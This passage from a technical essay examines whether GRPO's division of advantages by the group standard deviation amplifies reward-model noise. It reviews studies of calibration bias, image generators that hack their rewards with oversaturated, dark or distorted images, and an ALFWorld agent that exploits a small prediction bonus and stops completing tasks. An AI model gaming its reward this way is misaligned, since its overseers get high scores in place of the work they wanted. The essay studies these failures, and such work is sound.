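The signal, however, can shrink to zero. Noise with mean zero drops out of the expected gradient, so g depends only on f, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its length to √(Var f / V) · √E‖s‖². Dividing this limit by the square root of the noise limit gives an upper limit of √K · √(Var f)/τ on the update's signal-to-noise ratio. With K = 8, that upper limit is 5.7 for the group with large true differences and 0.57 for the other. V cancels out of this ratio, so dividing by √V does not change how noisy the update is relative to its signal.

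Gradient measurements are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and found that the reward's contribution to the gradient grew with the variance, but prompts with almost no variance still produced substantial gradients.

### Why the expected z-score is biased

The program recomputes σ for each group, so σ varies with the responses and rewards in that group. A response's average z-score over many groups may therefore not be proportional to its true advantage.

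Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 1 without any error. The average score is 0.14, so B is slightly worse than average. With two responses per prompt, z-scoring gives the higher-scoring response +1 and the lower-scoring one −1, as the previous section showed, while ties give zero. B is paired with A half the time and gets +1, and with C one time in ten and gets −1, so its average advantage is +0.4. Training therefore makes B more likely, although subtracting the mean alone would make it less likely.

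Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a similar bias in models that predict the probability of an event. In their simplest experiment, questions came from 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers, and the policy chose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Its reward was the log of the probability it had given to the answer that occurred. Reporting the true rate maximizes this reward on average. GRPO with division by the standard deviation instead learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. Its calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

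The cause is easiest to see when the predictions are close to the truth. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and a group's predictions cluster around 0.7 with a small standard deviation δ. A prediction that exceeds the others by x gains about x/0.7 in reward if the event happens and loses about x/0.3 if it doesn't. These cancel on average, since 0.7 · x/0.7 − 0.3 · x/0.3 = 0, so the raw reward doesn't push the policy in either direction. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is about δ/0.7 if the event happens and δ/0.3 if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss both x/δ, and the expected advantage becomes 0.7x/δ − 0.3x/δ = 0.4x/δ. Higher predictions now get a positive advantage on average, and the policy drifts towards certainty.

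Bereket and Leskovec derive the general formula. If p is the true rate, μ₁ and μ₀ are the policy's average rewards when the event does and doesn't happen, and σ₁ and σ₀ are the corresponding spreads, the expected advantage of a prediction is approximately

p(r₁ − μ₁)/(σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/(σ₀ + ε)

where r₁ and r₀ are its rewards in the two cases. The approximation assumes a large group and ignores the dependence between a group's mean and its standard deviation. Without the division, the expected advantage is proportional to the true one.

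The bias also appeared in a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using laboratory results as rewards. The calibration error was 0.292 with division by the group's spread and 0.036 without it. PPO, which doesn't divide by a group's spread, had an error of 0.038. Accuracy, the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%, was nearly the same in all three cases, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. In the simple experiment, changing how tightly the training objective clipped updates made almost no difference, which rules out clipping as the cause there.

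Sun and colleagues' bias proof for image generators leads to the same kind of formula, but with a factor 1/(σⱼ + ε) for each range of possible rewards instead of for each of two outcomes. The factor gives outcomes too much weight relative to their probability when they produce a small spread, and too little when the spread is large.

Random outcomes make this bias severe because all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, which changes every reward and the spread at once. A fixed reward model has no random outcome. Its σ still changes with the sampled responses, as the example with A, B and C shows, but we can't tell from Bereket and Leskovec's measurements how large the bias is with a reward model.

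### Weight across prompts and signal within a prompt

Once a group of responses has been scored, replacing σ with another positive divisor multiplies all the group's advantages by the same constant. This changes the prompt's weight relative to other prompts, but not the order of the responses, the sign of any advantage or the share of noise within the group.

The weighting of groups still affects the share of noise in the batch as a whole. In a batch with one group of each kind from the table, z-scoring makes the groups contribute equally to the squared advantages, and noise makes up 58% of the total. With mean subtraction alone, the group with large true differences contributes about 83% and noise falls to 33%. The other group is still 96% noise, but it has less influence. Sun and colleagues drop the per-prompt division for this reason, as does *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality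 in Language Model Generations* in its diversity experiments.

Mean subtraction still overweights the noisy group. If f and e are normally distributed, the best estimate of a response's true deviation from the average utility is its score's deviation multiplied by Var f/(Var f + τ²). That factor is 0.8 for the group with large true differences and 0.038 for the other. A trainer who knew τ would therefore give a deviation of 0.005 about 1/21 as much weight in the noisy group as in the other. Mean subtraction gives it equal weight in both groups, and z-scoring gives it about 2.2 times as much weight in the noisy one.

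Improving the signal within a group requires changing the scores themselves, for example by averaging several reward models to reduce τ. Better scoring instructions sometimes help too. When Zheng and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash score travel plans against a fixed rubric, the variance of its scores across rewrites fell from 1.57 to 0.82 for plans for eight people but rose from 0.45 to 0.70 for plans for two.

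Another proposal is to train the reward model to produce larger gaps between scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) recommends this because GRPO may reinforce responses at random when noise exceeds the true differences between them. Z-scoring cancels any uniform enlargement of the gaps, so the training helps only if it increases the true differences by a larger factor than the errors.

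## From amplified differences to reward hacking

By itself, dividing by the standard deviation only gives flat groups too much weight. Reward hacking would follow through a longer chain of events:

1. Training raises the probability of the kinds of response that score well, so the responses to any one prompt grow more alike.
2. Similar responses get similar scores, and σ shrinks.
3. With mean subtraction alone, the updates would shrink along with σ, but z-scoring keeps them large.
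4. As real differences in quality disappear, reward-model error makes up more of each advantage. Noise largely cancels across prompts, but a bias keeps moving the policy towards the overrated feature.

The reward model's score keeps rising throughout. Quality falls if the feature, taken far enough, makes responses worse.

### A feature that the reward model slightly overrates

Suppose eight responses to a prompt are equally good, and four of them contain a bulleted list, which the reward model overrates by b. Those four score q + b and the others score q. The mean is q + b/2 and every score is b/2 away from it, so σ is b/2. Z-scoring therefore gives +1 to the responses with lists and −1 to the others, whether b is 0.001 or 0.1. Subtracting only the mean gives ±b/2, which is ±0.0005 for the smaller bias and ±0.05 for the larger.

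An automatic checker that marked lists right and everything else wrong would produce the same z-scored advantages as the reward model, regardless of how many lists were in the group.

Suppose the policy uses a list with probability p, which starts at one half. With mean subtraction alone, the average update to the log odds of using a list is (7/8) · b · p(1 − p). At the start that is 0.00022 for b = 0.001 and 0.022 for b = 0.1, so the smaller bias needs 100 times as many steps to make lists equally common. With z-scoring, the average update starts at 0.46 for both biases.

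The KL penalty widens the difference. Suppose the program computes the KL divergence exactly and uses DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04. With mean subtraction alone, the policy stops changing once the log odds have shifted by 7b/(8β), so it ends up writing lists 50.5% of the time if b is 0.001 and 90% of the time if b is 0.1. With z-scoring, it ends up writing them more than 99% of the time in both cases.

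Noise mostly cancels out across prompts. Suppose the reward model overrates lists by b on a random half of all prompts and underrates them by b on the rest. Each prompt still produces an update of about 0.46, but the average over 1,000 prompts is typically only 0.015. Under z-scoring, how consistently an error favours one feature can therefore matter more than its size.

Real groups also contain differences in quality. If half the responses in a group contain lists and score an undeserved 0.01 higher, this list bonus adds a standard deviation of 0.005 to the scores, as much as the noise in the earlier two-group example. The bonus therefore makes up the same share of the squared advantage as that noise did, but it favors lists on every prompt.

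Once every response contains a list, having one no longer raises a response's relative reward, so training stops favoring lists. Z-scoring then enlarges whatever reward differences remain, which may come from another bias.

### Oversaturated and dark images

*Pref-GRPO* presents this process as the underlying cause of reward hacking in image generators. According to the paper, "illusory advantage" makes the policy over-update for trivial gains in score and become sensitive to errors in the reward model.

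The experiments use GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, on 5,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model generates eight images from the same initial noise, which probably makes them more alike. Some runs use ordinary scores as rewards, taken from HPSv2 (a version of the image–text network CLIP trained on human preferences), from HPSv2 and CLIP together, or from UnifiedReward (a multimodal language model trained to score images).

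The proposed method uses win rates instead. UnifiedReward-Think, a version of UnifiedReward that reasons before it answers, compares every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

The researchers built UniGenBench to measure how well images follow their prompts. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements. The trained model makes four images per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each image meets each requirement. On a sample of 400 judgments, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. The table also gives results on GenEval, an older benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, and on two learned measures of image quality.

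| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward score | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 3.09 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 3.08 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

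Training on HPSv2 scores produced oversaturated images. Image quality began to decline around step 160, while the reward kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward scores produced dark images. Adding CLIP to HPSv2 reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

The learned quality measures did not reflect the damage. The oversaturated HPSv2 model beat the original on both measures in the table, and on PickScore and ImageReward. Its UniGenBench and GenEval scores fell, which shows that it followed prompts less well. The model trained on UnifiedReward scores improved on every benchmark, so the evidence that it hacked its reward comes from how its images look.

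### What the win-rate experiment isolates

The winning method z-scores the win rates, so it still divides by their standard deviation. If the comparisons put eight images in a strict order, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Their standard deviation is always 0.327, and the advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. The squares of the advantages add up to eight, as they do for any eight z-scored rewards. A group of nearly identical images therefore produces a full-sized update whenever the comparison model puts them in a strict order.

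The method also uses a different reward model, so one run computes win rates from UnifiedReward's own scores to separate the effects of the two changes. On UniGenBench, the full method beats using ordinary UnifiedReward scores as the reward by 5.84 points. Converting those scores to win rates accounts for 0.70 points of the gain, and switching to a reasoning model that compares images directly accounts for the other 5.14. On GenEval, the conversion accounts for 0.85 of the 3.25 points gained.

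Converting the scores to win rates noticeably reduced the darkness of the images. If there are no ties, the conversion keeps the order of the images and changes only how the advantages are spread within the group. With raw scores, an image far ahead of seven similar ones can get an advantage of up to 2.65, whereas with win rates the best image always gets 1.53. The images may therefore be lighter more because of this cap on outliers than because of any change in how training treats flat groups.

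*Pref-GRPO* also cites the size of the spreads within groups. HPSv2 gave the smallest spread, UnifiedReward a larger one and win rates the largest, and the HPSv2 run went wrong sooner than the UnifiedReward run. But spread depends on the units of the score, which z-scoring cancels. In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) scored images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the average was 0.293 on HPSv2 and 3.31 on UnifiedReward. HPSv2 would therefore probably have a smaller spread even if both models separated good images from bad equally well. The relevant comparison is between each model's spread and its own errors.

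Every run in the table keeps the division by σ. *Pref-GRPO* argues that simpler fixes would slow learning, because scaling down the advantages amounts to lowering the learning rate. That is true only if every group's advantages shrink by the same factor, and a divisor that did not shrink with σ would reduce the advantages of flat groups most.

The paper also reports that HPSv2 prefers saturated colours, and that a policy that over-optimises for this preference saturates every image. When the researchers flipped each pairwise verdict with a probability of 10%, the results declined slightly but still beat every run that used ordinary scores. Both findings fit the idea that consistent errors do more harm than random ones, but they don't show how much the division adds to the harm.

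### A clip that restrains only one side

Wang and colleagues offer a rival explanation, in which the clip on policy updates is at fault. Generators such as FLUX.1-dev start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. During GRPO training, each step also adds a little fresh noise, so its result is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the model's prediction. The ratio ρ for a step is the probability density of this draw under the policy in training, divided by its density under the old policy. If Δμ is the difference between the two policies' predictions, h the size of the added noise and ξ the random draw, then

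log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2h²) − (Δμ · ξ) / h

The last term averages zero, so log ρ is negative on average and ρ tends to be below 1. When ρ is below 1, the clip limits the updates that discourage low-scoring images but not those that encourage high-scoring ones.

Wang and colleagues measured this in Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to these generators. No ratio exceeded the upper limit, but many fell below the lower one at the last denoising step. These measurements are stronger evidence than the formula, because the average of log ρ equals minus the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one, and so is negative for language models too. The failure also requires more than one update per set of samples, since ρ is exactly 1 during the first update.

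Their correction, GRPO-Guard, adds ‖Δμ‖²/(2h²) back to log ρ and multiplies the result by h. This centres the log ratio on zero and makes its spread similar at every denoising step. It also reweights the steps, reducing the difference in their gradient sizes from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5. GRPO-Guard still z-scores the advantages.

The table compares the standard and corrected methods after equal numbers of training steps. The gold score averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1.

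| Generator and training reward | Reward before training | Reward, standard | Reward, corrected | Gold, standard | Gold, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, text rendering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
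| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

The correction raised the gold score in all five cases at almost the same training reward. Both methods use the division, so some of the damage in the standard runs came from something else. In a separate test on text rendering, centring the log ratio alone considerably reduced the decline. However, two of the corrected Stable Diffusion runs still ended below the untrained generator, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward itself.

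The gold score fell only in runs with rule-based rewards. GenEval checks objects, colours and positions, and the text-rendering reward checks the words in the picture. Neither measures image quality, so a policy can raise either score with ugly images without exploiting any small error in a learned reward model. In the text-rendering run, lettering gradually filled more of each picture.

PickScore is learned from human preferences, and training on it raised the gold score by 16% even without the correction. But the people in those images had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces across random seeds. The three models behind the gold score evidently did not penalize these flaws enough, just as the quality measures in the FLUX.1-dev experiments did not penalize oversaturation. The near-identical faces are also an example of the first step in the process, in which responses grow more alike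 as training proceeds.

The two explanations are compatible. When a group's rewards are nearly equal, z-scoring can give an image a large positive advantage for a trivially higher reward. Without a working clip, that advantage could move the policy further before the next set of samples. Separating the two effects would take four runs with the same reward model, one for each combination of division by the standard deviation (on or off) and clip (corrected or not).

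### Blind spots in the reward models

Reward hacking also occurs in image generators that don't work by denoising. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained Janus-Pro, which produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Wang and colleagues' formula for normally distributed steps does not apply to Janus-Pro.

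Hong and colleagues trained the model for about 3,000 steps on several rewards. HPSv2 represented human preference, while Grounding DINO, an object detector, and ORM, a multimodal language model, measured how well an image matched its prompt. A fourth run combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO. Each reward mostly improved related measures and made others worse. HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well, and its measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less diversity and realism. The combined reward was more stable, but its images still looked oversaturated.

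All four runs also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with one image in each pair free of such errors. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about what chance would give. An aesthetic predictor did so in 84 pairs and MANIQA, an image-quality model, in 80, so both slightly favoured the flawed images. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. UnifiedReward scored the clean image higher in 86 pairs, the flawed image higher in 24 and the two equally in 92.

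Some of the gaps behind these counts are tiny. For a prompt about a wooden table and a fabric hat, HPSv2 scored the clean image 0.2878 and the flawed one 0.2893. In a group of two, z-scoring would turn this difference of 0.0015 into −1 for the clean image and +1 for the flawed one. Over many prompts, HPSv2's errors on these flaws would largely cancel, since it ranked the clean image higher about as often as the flawed one. But HPSv2 would do little to stop the flaws from spreading if training for brighter colours happened to introduce them.

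Hong and colleagues reduced the hacking by changing the reward. They used about 200 images to tune a question that asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and added the probability of "no" to the training reward. A GPT-4o judge rated realism on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with HPSv2 alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, while training it with HPSv2 and the added reward raised realism to 0.66. The aesthetics rating was 0.65 with HPSv2 alone and 0.58 with the added reward, both above the starting point of 0.55. They compared rewards, not normalization methods, so their results show which errors a policy exploits but not how much z-scoring speeds up the exploitation.

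### Removing only the division

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (July 2026) has the clearest experiment on the division. It trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a simulation in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. The agent makes four attempts at each task, with at most 50 steps per attempt, and earns 10 points for success and none for failure.

The small bonus described earlier rewards the agent for predicting what it will observe next. A rule compares each prediction with the actual observation and gives an accuracy Φ between 0 and 1. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times the change in Φ since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to 0.1 times the difference between the last Φ and the first. The total is therefore always between -0.1 and 0.1, which looks harmless next to the 10 points for success.

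The program computes one mean and one standard deviation over all the steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values. In groups where all four attempts failed, z-scoring turned the bonus and a small penalty for invalid commands into advantages with magnitudes between 5 and 9. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the magnitudes stayed around 0.1.

The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is a more thorough test of the final model on 140 games.

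| Training run | Success late in training | Success in final test |
|---|---|---|
| Z-scoring, no bonus | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Z-scoring, bonus | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Mean subtraction only, bonus | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| Mean subtraction only, no bonus | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Z-scoring, bonus, groups of failures dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Z-scoring, random bonus with the same variance | 23.4% | not tested |

With z-scoring and the bonus, success improved at first, then fell, and reached zero at training step 85 of 150. By the end the agent had drifted towards familiar, predictable situations. It predicted its observations perfectly, used all 50 of its allowed steps and completed almost nothing. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in a dark room.

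A run that differed only in omitting the division by the standard deviation matched the ordinary baseline's success rate. The bonus brought no benefit, since mean subtraction did just as well without it. Dropping the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, though it reduced performance somewhat. This supports the view that those groups caused most of the damage. The 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter models also collapsed under z-scoring.

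Removing the division worked only when it was done from the start of training. Switching to mean subtraction 70 steps after a policy had collapsed left success at zero at all 11 later checks. Because the policy no longer succeeded at anything, the task reward gave it nothing to learn from.

The random bonus had the same variance as the prediction bonus, but the agent could not control it. It roughly halved the success rate without causing a collapse. Noise in flat groups can therefore slow learning badly even though, unlike bias, it does not draw the policy towards one behaviour. A bonus that the agent can control does not always cause a collapse either. When the agent was rewarded for improving prediction accuracy, success dropped to 28.1%.

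Most of these runs used a single random seed, and healthy runs varied by 4 to 17 percentage points between seeds. The fall to zero is much larger than that, and it also happened with a second seed. The comparison with the random bonus, a gap of 26 points in one run, is less certain.

### How far the result carries over to learned rewards

The same arithmetic applies to a learned reward model. When the responses in a group are equally good, the model's errors take the place of the bonus. A policy can also learn to exploit a reward model's bias toward long answers or saturated colours.

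But in ALFWorld, failures made the problem worse, which may not happen in preference training. As the agent failed more often, more groups contained only failures, and the bonus had more influence on training. In a run with eight attempts per group, the share of all-failure groups rose from around 0.5–0.6 to 1. In preference training, flat groups are likely to be most common on prompts that the policy already answers well. If optimizing for a bias starts to spoil some answers, quality will vary more, and a reward model that detects the damage will give the spoiled answers clearly lower scores. The spread then grows and the bias loses influence. This correction fails when the reward model can't detect the damage, and Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs suggest that HPSv2 can't detect structural errors.

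Pooling up to 200 steps also allows larger advantages, about 14 at most, compared with 2.65 for a group of eight responses with one score each. A collapse as fast as the one on ALFWorld is therefore less likely with ordinary groups, although smaller pushes in the same direction can still add up.

A second experiment in the same paper is closer to preference training. WebShop is a simulated online shop that gives a graded score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent's purchase matches a request, so the rewards in a group are rarely all equal. With a catalogue of 1,000 products, the baseline succeeded 60.4% of the time. Adding the prediction bonus under z-scoring cut this to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it to 59.4%. Graded rewards don't prevent the failure when they vary little within a group.

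Even so, all the agents came from one model family, and a rule rather than a learned preference model computed both the bonus and the shop's score. The experiment therefore can't show how large or how consistent a learned model's errors are in flat groups. Sun and colleagues' image-generation runs without per-prompt division use learned rewards and come closer to testing that.

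## Dropping the division or scaling by the whole batch

On ALFWorld, mean subtraction alone prevented the collapse that z-scoring caused, but those rewards came from a rule, not a learned model. With a learned reward model, skipping the division leaves the advantages in the model's own units. Batch scaling is a compromise that subtracts each group's mean and then divides every advantage in the batch by the same standard deviation. This keeps the overall size of the advantages predictable, and groups with nearly equal rewards still have much less influence than groups with widely spread rewards.

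### Two groups in one batch

Suppose a batch contains only the two CLIPScore groups, with scores 0.01 apart in the wide group and 0.001 apart in the narrow one. Z-scoring gives both groups a top advantage of 1.342. Subtracting each group's mean leaves deviations of ±0.015 and ±0.005 in the wide group and ±0.0015 and ±0.0005 in the narrow one. The squares of these eight deviations add up to 0.000505, so batch scaling divides each deviation by their standard deviation, √(0.000505/8) = 0.00795.

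| Image | Z-scoring | Mean subtraction only | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the wide group | 1.342 | 0.0150 | 1.888 |
| Second in the wide group | 0.447 | 0.0050 | 0.629 |
| Best in the narrow group | 1.342 | 0.0015 | 0.189 |
| Second in the narrow group | 0.447 | 0.0005 | 0.063 |

The other two images in each group get the same values with a minus sign. Mean subtraction and batch scaling both keep the tenfold difference between the groups. Within one batch, their results differ only by a common factor, here about 126, so the choice between them matters only when the typical spread changes between batches or reward models.

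A program could also compute the batch's standard deviation from the raw scores, before subtracting the group means. In this example, the result is 0.00879, which lowers every advantage by about 10%. The effect could be much larger with a preference-trained reward model, whose average score on each prompt means little. If those averages had a standard deviation of 3 and the typical standard deviation within a group were 0.5, the divisor would be about 3.04, and every advantage would be about six times smaller for reasons unrelated to the responses.

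Batch scaling also raises the limit on a single advantage. In a batch of 32 groups of eight, the squared advantages add up to 256, and one response can account for most of that total. Its advantage can reach √(256 · 7/8), or about 15, compared with 2.65 under z-scoring. One bad score can therefore weaken the signal from every other prompt, whereas under z-scoring it distorts only its own group. The earlier group had seven scores from 1.0 to 1.6 and a mistaken 10 from the reward model. In a batch with 31 groups whose scores run from 1.0 to 1.7, the response with the mistaken score gets an advantage of 13.7. The best response in each ordinary group gets 0.63, compared with 1.53 if all 32 groups were ordinary.

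### A language model with a learned reward

The clearest test with a learned reward comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. The paper introduced DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from one another. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt and 32 prompts per step. The reward came from Athene-RM-8B, a Bradley–Terry reward model.

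They tested three versions of the reward, each with and without the division. The first was the quality score alone. The second multiplied that score by a measure of how many of a response's four-word sequences appeared in no other response in the group. The third, DARLING itself, multiplied it by the share of the group's other responses that a trained classifier judged to differ in meaning. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

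| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with → without division | Creative writing, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 57.01 → 61.18 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 57.76 → 66.46 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × distinct meanings (DARLING) | 62.17 → 65.34 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Results improved without the division in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, DARLING's creative-writing score fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance because the reported margins of error are about 3 to 4 points either way. The 7-point gain with the quality reward is more substantial, though the two intervals overlap slightly.

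AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points in all three pairs, so longer answers don't explain the gains. The effect on variety was small when the reward measured only quality. The untrained model gave 5.28 distinct answers, so GRPO removed most of the variety whether or not it divided by the standard deviation.

The researchers repeated the quality-only comparison on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Base, using a checker that marked each answer 1 or 0. Average single-attempt accuracy on four competition benchmarks was 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it. The chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right was 53.42% with the division and 53.37% without it. They attribute the null result to the lack of noise in the checker's verdicts. The narrow range of σ under right-or-wrong rewards may matter just as much, because it limits how much distortion the division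 can cause.

The chatbot runs have an important weakness as a test of noise amplification. The reported settings list one learning rate, 0.000001, and one KL coefficient, 0.001, with no adjustment for the size of the advantages and no comparison at equal KL divergence. Dropping the division therefore changed more than the weights of the prompts. The training objective with the division is, leaving out the clip,

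(r − m)/σ − β · KL = (1/σ) · [(r − m) − βσ · KL]

In units of reward, the penalty's coefficient is βσ with the division and β without it. If a typical group's spread σ were 2, dropping the division would halve the penalty relative to a point of reward, and if it were 0.5, the penalty would double. Gao and colleagues' curves show that a policy's true quality depends on how far it has moved from its starting point, so one of the two models may be better only because it stopped at a better distance.

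The researchers also trained only one model per setting and did not break down the results by each prompt's reward spread. The gains are consistent with their explanation that z-scoring amplifies noise, but the experiment does not show that the flat groups caused them.

### Raising advantages to a power

Sun and colleagues consider mean subtraction an improvement but not a sufficient one, because a noisy deviation still counts in proportion to its size. Their method, Super-Linear Advantage Shaping (SLAS), makes small deviations count for even less. With Δr = r − m, the advantage becomes

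A = sign(Δr) · |Δr|^(1+γ)

They combine it with batch scaling. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary batch scaling, and a larger γ gives more weight to the largest deviations. With γ = 1, the best image in the wide CLIPScore group gets an advantage of about 1.99 and the best in the narrow group gets about 0.02, which is a 100-fold difference, compared with 10-fold at γ = 0. Within each group, the best image's advantage rises from three times the second's to nine times.

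Sun and colleagues derive the formula by finding the small change δπ in the policy's probabilities that gains the most reward for a given penalty. If the penalty is the KL divergence, which for small changes is half the sum of (δπ)²/π over all responses, the best change is proportional to π · A, which is what mean subtraction gives. SLAS divides each response's term in the penalty by |A|^γ, so that moving towards high-advantage responses is penalized less. The best change is then proportional to π · sign(A)|A|^(1+γ).

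The derivation can't support the assumption that small advantages are mostly noise, because that assumption is built into this choice of cost. The result is also exact only if the shaped advantages average zero, which they do when rewards are spread symmetrically around the mean but not in general. The power depends only on the deviation, so a deviation of 0.005 gets the same advantage whether the differences in its group are noise or real. A mistaken score far from the rest gets even more weight than under batch scaling. In the batch with the mistaken 10, that response's deviation is about 22 times the top deviation in an ordinary group, and with γ = 1 the ratio of their advantages would be about 470.

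To test SLAS, Sun and colleagues compared it with DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators and z-scores rewards within each prompt. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX.1-dev on a mixture of HPS-v2.1 and CLIP scores, which vary little within a prompt. The table shows how well the images followed their prompts on benchmarks that did not supply the training reward.

| Generator and benchmark | Before training | DanceGRPO | SLAS |
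|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.08 | 60.64 | 62.60 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.22 | 65.72 | 68.32 |

On FLUX.1-dev, SLAS avoided DanceGRPO's drop on GenEval but hardly improved on the untrained generator. Its score for counting objects fell from 0.74 to 0.64, while DanceGRPO's fell to 0.52. On long prompts, SLAS left the generator worse than before training, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the short prompts in their training data. Both methods lowered the score for rendering text on short prompts from 37.64 to 28.16.

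*Pref-GRPO* warns that scaling advantages down may only slow learning, but SLAS reached a higher training reward than DanceGRPO on both HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore. DanceGRPO made no lasting progress on CLIPScore. SLAS's benchmark gains therefore didn't come from optimizing its reward less.

But SLAS makes two changes at once, and no run in the main experiments or appendices uses batch scaling without the power, or mean subtraction alone. The improvement over DanceGRPO could therefore come entirely from dropping the per-prompt division. Sun and colleagues also do not report the value of γ.

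### Averaged human votes

The recommender study by Li, Jiang and colleagues compares group scaling with batch scaling directly. Their model reads a Reddit user's request for films and writes a ranked list of 20 titles. It samples eight lists for each request, and the program compares their rewards at each position in the ranking. Group scaling divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards at that position, while batch scaling divides by the standard deviation at that position over all 384 lists in a step.

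People who answer the same request rarely name the same films. The standard recipe scores a list against one randomly chosen person's suggestions, and the choice of person accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging the reward over everyone who replied removes this noise but produces fractions such as 1/40, which group scaling can make as large as a unanimous vote.

The table gives results for a 2-billion-parameter model. Recall is the percentage of a person's suggested titles that appear in the model's list. Recall per person counts a request once for every person who answered it, and recall per request counts each request once.

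| Reward | Requests sampled | Recall per person, group → batch scaling | Recall per request, group → batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's suggestions | Once per person | 20.97 → 20.43 | 20.94 → 19.92 |
| One person's suggestions | Equally | 21.13 → 20.93 | 22.13 → 22.19 |
| Average over everyone | Equally | 22.53 → 21.95 | 23.41 → 23.60 |

With the averaged reward, the differences were small: batch scaling scored 0.58 points lower than group scaling on one measure and 0.19 higher on the other. Across ten combinations of model and dataset with the one-person reward, group scaling did better in six and batch scaling in four. The choice of scaling mattered less than averaging the votes, which raised recall per person by 1.40 points under group scaling and 1.02 under batch scaling.

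Group scaling failed badly once, in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the averaged reward with no control on list length. The KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps, while the batch-scaled version kept improving. The 2-billion-parameter runs, which had a length control, trained normally under both kinds of scaling, so Li, Jiang and colleagues treat the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

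This case is rare in their data because half of the requests have only one or two responders (41% have one), so the averaged reward is often still 1 or 0. A title that one person in 40 suggested may also be a good recommendation, whereas a gap of 0.001 between two reward-model scores may be noise. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what happens when a learned reward model scores eight similar answers.

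### The case for keeping the division

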